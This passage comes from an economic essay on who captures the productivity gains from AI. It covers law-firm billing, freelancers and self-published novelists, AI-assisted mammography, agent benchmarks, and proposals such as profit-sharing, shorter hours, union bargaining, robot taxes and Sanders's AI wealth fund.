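In 2025, those firms on average raised their rates by 7.3%, employed 2.9% more lawyers and made 13% more profit. Spending per associate rose by only 3.8%, so partners seem to have gained much more than associates. AI may have had little to do with these gains, since Thomson Reuters attributes the strong demand for lawyers mainly to trade wars and regulatory upheaval.

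The growth continued into 2026, although Thomson Reuters had forecast that demand would be shrinking by the middle of the year. Large firms' revenue rose by an average of 12.4% in the first half, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026), which attributes part of the increase to AI-related work. That work could include advising clients about AI as well as using it. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* also mentions record increases in billing rates. Profits didn't always keep up. The Law Reporters' *Rising Expenses, AI Investments Offset Strong Demand and Billing Rate Growth* (2026) reports that AI spending and other costs offset much of the added revenue in the first quarter.

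Faster work may not have hurt firms yet because clients weren't paying for all of the slower work. On average, firms collect 85.6% of the value of associates' time and write off the rest. If an associate works 100 hours at $600, the firm collects about $51,400 of a possible $60,000. AI could remove 14 of those hours without costing the firm anything, if they are the hours it was writing off. Once AI saves more than that, the firm has to find the associate other work, raise its rates or accept less money.

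The 2.9% rise in headcount covers lawyers at every level, so it doesn't show whether firms are hiring as many new graduates as before. Experienced lawyers earn more than twice as much as beginners in the Dallas Fed's wage data. Associates could end up like junior programmers if AI takes over the drafting that teaches them the job.

Fixed prices appear to be much more common in Britain and Ireland than in America. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* puts fixed or flat fees at 53% of matters and hourly billing at 32%. But these are shares of matters, while the American 90% is a share of money. A simple will at a fixed price counts as much in the British and Irish figures as a lawsuit billed hourly for millions, so the difference in how lawyers charge may be smaller than it appears.

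AI can also raise income at a firm that bills by the hour if it shortens unbillable work, such as administration. Clio, which sells software to law firms, projects that lawyers will bill for 42% of their working day in 2026, up from 39% in 2025. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* found that more than 70% of solo lawyers and small firms used AI, but fewer than 33% had increased their revenue with it. They reported faster work and less stress, which benefits lawyers who own their firms and can finish work earlier.

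Law firms' clients have been slow to ask for a share of the gains from AI. Thomson Reuters cites surveys in which more than 80% of companies' senior lawyers said they didn't require outside firms to use AI, and most clients don't know whether their firms use it. Clients may take work away from firms instead of bargaining over it. In a 2024 survey, 52% of company lawyers expected more work to move in-house within five years. Licensing rules restrict who can sell legal advice, but they don't stop a company's own lawyers from using AI to do work that outside firms used to do.

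Management consultants often quote a price for a whole project, so when AI shortens the work they can keep more of the saving than a lawyer who bills by the hour. The evidence on how AI affects their work is better than the evidence on how it affects their fees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which access to the language model GPT-4 improved consultants' answers on some tasks but could make them worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Clients who can't tell good advice from bad until they have acted on it will find it hard to judge how much the advice is worth.

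### Freelancers and novelists

Freelancers feel a fall in demand sooner than employees, because nobody pays them between jobs. Malo and colleagues cite Demirci and colleagues (2025), who found that demand for easily automated freelance work weakened relative to demand for work that requires manual skills. Like Fiverr's falling revenue, this comparison doesn't show what happened to the lost work.

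A freelancer can earn far more per hour with a coding agent and still earn less each month. Suppose a contractor used to build four features a month like the export feature, at a fixed $2,400 each, earning $9,600 for 160 hours of work. With the agent, each feature takes four hours and brings in $2,350 after fees. If one of the four jobs disappears, the contractor's income falls to $7,050 a month for 12 hours of work. The contractor has plenty of time to take on more jobs, but so does every other contractor with an agent, and they are all looking for the same jobs.

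Novelists who publish their own books have a similar problem on a larger scale. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. AI-detection software found AI text in almost no new books before 2023 but in more than 60% at times during 2025.

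Quality here means how much people use a book, judged mainly by how many ratings it gets. Average quality fell, and books with AI text got about 61% fewer ratings than comparable books without it. Much of this gap arises because inexperienced and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. Only a little over a third of the gap remains in comparisons between books by the same author.

Readers still gained a little. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before, but lower-ranked new books were better. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised readers' consumer surplus by about 7% in 2025, a small gain given that the number of titles tripled. They also found that authors who were active before AI published more afterward.

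Publishing more doesn't mean earning more, however. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, to daily sales records. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while their total revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per title fell 54%. This probably exaggerates the decline. The sample includes only books published since January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new, while later quarters include older books whose sales may have faded.

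Comparing only advance orders and each book's first 90 days on sale avoids that problem. By this measure, revenue per selling book was lower in 2025 than in 2023 in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text, it was lower in every genre except fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where it rose by 35%. AI use began latest and was lowest in that genre. This pattern is what one would expect if AI books were taking sales from other authors, though readers' tastes may have changed too.

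Unlike most salaried programmers, these novelists own their work, but ownership hasn't protected them. Copyright stops other people from copying a novel but not from publishing thousands of new ones for the same readers. Amazon takes its commission no matter who wrote the book. A salaried developer, by contrast, doesn't immediately lose pay when a stranger releases a similar app.

The authors' losses could matter in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on books, the judge suggested that a flood of competing works might defeat a fair use defence, but noted that the case lacked evidence of one. Chakrabarty and colleagues now provide some of that evidence.

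### Gains that go to patients

Swedish radiologists mostly work for a salary in a publicly funded health system, so neither they nor their patients directly make money when AI helps read breast scans faster. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

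For every 1,000 women with cancer, AI-supported screening would find 67 more cancers at screening. The benefit to these women is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The time saved belongs to the health system, which can use it to shorten other waiting lists or employ fewer radiologists. A private clinic that charged a fixed fee per scan could use the same tool and keep the saving as profit. Checking the AI's work also takes much longer than in software. Tests can reveal an error in a coding agent's program within seconds, but a cancer that a screening tool misses may not be found for a year or more.

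### How much of a whole job AI can do

Tools like these help a person with part of a job. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a harder test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

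An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still take work from freelancers. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project and an agent's attempt costs $50. If the client can check the result for $100, trying the agent first costs $150, plus a 58.7% chance of having to pay the freelancer anyway. That averages $737. If checking costs $400, the average rises to $1,037, and the client would save money by hiring the freelancer directly. An agent with the same success rate would therefore take more work from people whose output is cheap to check, as code often is, than from people whose output takes another expert to judge.

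Employees' work seems harder to hand over completely. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings.

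A score of 82% doesn't let an employer cut labor by 82%, because someone still has to find what is wrong with the work, which can take as long as doing it properly in the first place. The models also judged quality poorly, rating their own output above better work by people. A software company can partly compensate by running tests, but a law firm that let a model review a brief it wrote might not learn of a weak argument until the other side's lawyers found it.

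## Contracts and policies that would change the split

Salaried developers usually have no contractual right to a share of the profits, though their contracts could include one, as law firm partnership agreements do. Employers, unions and politicians have proposed many ways to divide the gains from AI differently, most of them based on a view about who deserves the money.

### What each side thinks it is owed

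Pant sets out the employers' case in *Who keeps the AI dividend?* before rejecting it. The employer pays for AI licences, staff training and connecting the tools to its other systems. It also bears the risk that work gets slower before it gets faster, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Employers can add that they already own the output and pay the same salary in a week when the agent produces nothing usable.

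Pant replies that employers also paid for spreadsheet software, yet nobody thinks a financial analyst deserves no credit for using Excel well. A narrower and stronger reply is that paying for a tool entitles the employer to recover its cost and earn a return for the risk. In the earlier example, $6,000 of tools produced $40,000 of extra output, and paying for the tools doesn't determine who should get the other $34,000. Neither does owning the code, because the company and the developer still have to agree on a wage.

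Workers complain that they get little of the benefit and most of the risk. Freese (2026) points out in *We are automating both sides of the bargaining table* that an employee who cuts a four-hour task to one hour usually gives the employer three more hours of capacity. If the employer finds that a whole department needs less labour, employees face a hiring freeze or redundancies.

*If you're 10x more productive with AI* (Tech Workers Coalition, September 2026) illustrates the complaint with a worker who produces €5 of value and earns €2, leaving €3 for the boss. If AI makes the worker ten times as productive and the wage stays the same, the boss gets €48. The article expresses doubt that such large gains are common, but raises the question of where the money would go if they were real.

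The boss makes €48 only by selling ten times as much at the old price and paying nothing for AI. If competition cut the price to a tenth, the whole output would sell for €5, and the boss would be back to €3 minus the AI bill. The gain would go to customers and none of it to the worker, so the complaint about pay would still hold even though the boss wouldn't be getting rich.

Workers also argue that they use their skill to direct the tools. Pant argues that knowing when to use AI is part of the work, as the consultants' mixed results with GPT-4 suggest. Employers can reply that they already pay senior staff for this kind of judgement.

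Millions of programmers wrote the code that trained the tools, and few of them work for the invoicing company. Their past work is a better argument for paying them than for giving a raise to whoever now uses the agent.

Customers and the public have a claim too. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes his view that AI is based on "the collective knowledge of humanity". But every textbook and computer program draws on shared knowledge, and the public doesn't normally claim half of the proceeds. The argument may justify some public share, but it doesn't show whether that share should be 5% or 50%.

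### Profit-sharing and company shares

Some of the most generous profit-sharing today is at the South Korean companies that make memory chips for AI. SK hynix puts 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, reports that the company expected a profit of 250 trillion won this year. A tenth of that, divided among about 35,000 employees, is roughly 700 million won each, or about $510,000.

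Even at that level, workers cared whether the company paid them in cash or shares. In August, union members rejected by 25 votes a deal to pay 60% of the bonus in shares. In September, 57% voted to accept half cash and half shares, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*.

Samsung created a similar pool in May, worth 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit. According to *메모리 빅2 성과급 주식으로…삼성전자 DS 100%·하이닉스 60%* (권 and 박, 2026), the scheme runs for ten years and pays entirely in shares, two-thirds of which employees must hold for one or two years. The chip division earned 89.2 trillion of Samsung's 89.5 trillion won in second-quarter profit. A union based mainly in the division that makes phones and appliances is protesting the gap in rewards. A software company could have the same dispute between the team whose product sells and the team that maintains internal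 tools.

Profit-sharing moves money from shareholders to employees, but only while there is a profit. SK hynix can pay so much because the AI boom has made memory chips extremely profitable. In the earlier software example, a developer with a 10% share of the extra profit would get $3,400 a year if prices held, $1,000 if they fell by 10%, and nothing if they fell by 15%. In *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, Nam (2026) doesn't expect these bonuses to become the norm even in South Korea.

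*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report that Senator Sanders commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, proposes requiring large US corporations to give workers at least 20% of the company's stock. Shares can be valuable before a company makes a profit, so they suit startups better than bonuses do. But a developer who holds a lot of their employer's stock could lose their job and much of their savings at the same time.

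### Pay tied to output

Pant proposes gain-sharing, in which a company measures output before and after a change and gives workers a fixed part of the improvement. Unlike profit-sharing, this could pay developers for better work in a year when the company loses money for other reasons.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. Agents have increased commits and pull requests far more than finished software, so a company that paid bonuses per pull request could double them and have little more to sell. Pant suggests adjusting for quality, which is sensible but requires someone to judge quality. The company could also raise the target each year, as customer-support companies commonly do.

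Pant also proposes that software agencies charge for results instead of hours, so that they keep the savings when an AI agent shortens a job. Pant heads a software company, so the proposal partly serves that company's interests. An agency's engineers gain only if their contracts give them a share of the savings.

### Shorter hours for the same pay

A developer on $150,000 who goes from 40 hours a week to 36 without a pay cut earns about $80 an hour instead of $72. Some workers already do this informally. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle) describes research by Zoom in which workers got back about 30 minutes a day and used part of it for errands and exercise. Managers may be better placed to do this. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers don't say AI has shortened theirs.

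The Tech Workers Coalition article advises workers to assess their situation and then work fewer hours. It argues that employers are unlikely to raise pay voluntarily, so working less is the more direct way for workers to gain. But someone who does this alone risks looking lazy beside colleagues who use the saved time to produce more, a risk that a formal agreement removes.

OpenAI has proposed trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026) with no change in pay (Fortune, 2026). The Senate staff report calls for a 32-hour week nationwide. The TUC (2026), the federation of British trade unions, dismisses OpenAI's offer as a "jaded promise".

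Cutting the work week from 40 hours to 32 keeps output constant only if workers produce 25% more per hour. Chen and Stratton's data suggest that agents have raised firms' finished work by at most 12%, which would be enough to keep output constant with a week of just under 36 hours. At 32 hours, even a company with the full 12% gain would finish about 10% less work than it did before AI.

Better organisation might make up some of the difference. Pant cites a British trial of shorter hours with about 2,900 workers at 61 organisations, in which 71% of workers reported less burnout and revenue rose by 1.4% over six months. But the organisations chose to take part, and many probably expected shorter hours to succeed.

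Shorter hours could also help people outside the company. If ten developers each work four fewer hours a week and the company still needs that work done, it could hire another person full-time, though it could also assign the work to an AI agent.

### Recorded work and personal agent setups

Employers can use recordings of their staff to train AI, and employees usually get nothing beyond their salary. Tech Policy Press reports that former Oracle employees claim the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them. A contract could require consent or extra pay for such recordings, or forbid using them to train a replacement.

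Existing agreements are weaker. Under one that Pant describes, the video-game company ZeniMax Media must give notice when it introduces AI and bargain with the union over the effects. Workers can then ask to be paid for recordings, but the agreement doesn't guarantee payment. In the Netherlands, Techwerkers (2026) argues that an order to use language models may count as a change in working conditions. If so, the employer may need the consent of the works council, which staff elect, and the council could ask for limits on recording in return.

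Developers also build up written instructions, scripts and notes that make agents work the way they like. The employer generally owns this setup, so a developer who resigns may lose it. A contract clause could let developers take the general parts and leave anything confidential behind. They would then be more productive in a new job from the first day, which would make an outside offer more likely and a raise easier to get. The clause would lose its value if new models needed less instruction.

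### Collective bargaining

Collective bargaining can shift to workers any part of the gain that the employer still holds, as pay, time or security. *Meet the workers taking on big tech*, by Blakeley, reports that United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union, says it has won headline pay rises of 20–30%. The union's figure doesn't show what members would have got without the union.

Unions and organisers disagree about how much leverage workers have. The organisers interviewed in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) say AI has eroded the leverage that technology workers had a few years ago. The TUC sees significant leverage now, because few British companies have adopted AI and voters are starting to care about it. The fall in job-to-job moves supports the organisers' more pessimistic view for most programmers, but Labor Notes, a publication for union activists,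 argues that experienced programmers have gained leverage because companies need them to fix AI's mistakes.

Employers can also cut jobs before workers unionize. According to the TUC, TikTok announced more than 400 redundancies among its London content moderators a week before they were due to vote on joining a union. The company cited AI and offshoring, and the union is suing it for union-busting.

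Protections for employees don't help people the company never hires. Hotel workers in Las Vegas have a contract that pays $2,000 for each year of service if AI eliminates their job. On those terms, a developer with ten years' service would get $20,000, about seven weeks' pay on a $150,000 salary, but a graduate who can't find a first job would get nothing. Costly redundancy terms could also make employers more reluctant to hire beginners. Labor Notes suggests that senior programmers use their leverage to demand training for the next generation, which would at least be aimed at the people redundancy pay leaves out.

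### Payments for training data

A licence fee would move money from AI vendors to the people whose work trained the models. The $1.5 billion book settlement of 2025 was a single payment, but a fee could also be a share of revenue. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, 1% of it would be about $678 million a year. Split equally among 6.15 million GitHub contributors, this would give each person about $110 a year.

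Paying according to how often agents use a package would direct more of the money to the maintainers who keep it working. It would do little for salaried programmers, because their employers would receive the payments. Vendors might also recover the cost by charging more for agents.

### Competition policy

Competition policy would move more of the gain to customers by keeping agents and software cheap. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that regulators should look at the whole supply chain, not just the number of companies that make models. A company that owns a cloud platform, a model and popular office software can reserve scarce chips for itself and compete with its own customers. Open-weight models make it easier for rivals to enter the market, but those rivals still need chips and computing power.

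Sanders's bill would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them. The separation is meant to limit a tax to the AI business, but it could also make it harder for a company to favour its own model in its other products.

Programmers may not benefit from any of this, because a successful competition policy could remove the profits that a profit-sharing scheme depends on.

### Taxes on AI and capital

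The Senate staff report calls for a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. If the tax doubled the $50 agent fee for the export feature, the feature would cost $340 instead of $290, still far below the $2,400 cost of writing it by hand. A moderate tax on agents would therefore raise money without preserving many coding jobs.

Taxes on profits or investment gains don't make each use of an agent more expensive. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax to finance a basic income in a future where AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Such payments could reach people who never got a programming job, which an employment contract can't do. A profits tax collects nothing from a company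 that makes a loss, as Anthropic did last quarter, but a capital gains tax could still collect money when the company's shareholders sell.

### Public wealth funds

Under Sanders's bill, published on June 18, 2026, AI companies that sell more than $200 million a year would have to pay a single tax by handing over half their stock. His office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion. The government could spend 5% of that each year, at first to pay each person more than $1,000 and later to fund needs such as housing and health care.

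The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. Because the public would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies aren't profitable.

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are unlike the industries that usually finance such funds. Alaska's fund, for example, receives royalties on oil that companies are already selling. A stake in AI companies might pay nothing for years, although the public would still own shares that could gain value.

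Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but the general idea has wider support. President Trump has talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Neither has endorsed Sanders's terms, which also include voting control. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, and Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* emphasises how much power the commission would have. Sanders wants it to be able to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. If the commission blocked a profitable coding agent to protect programmers, it would also reduce everyone else's dividends.
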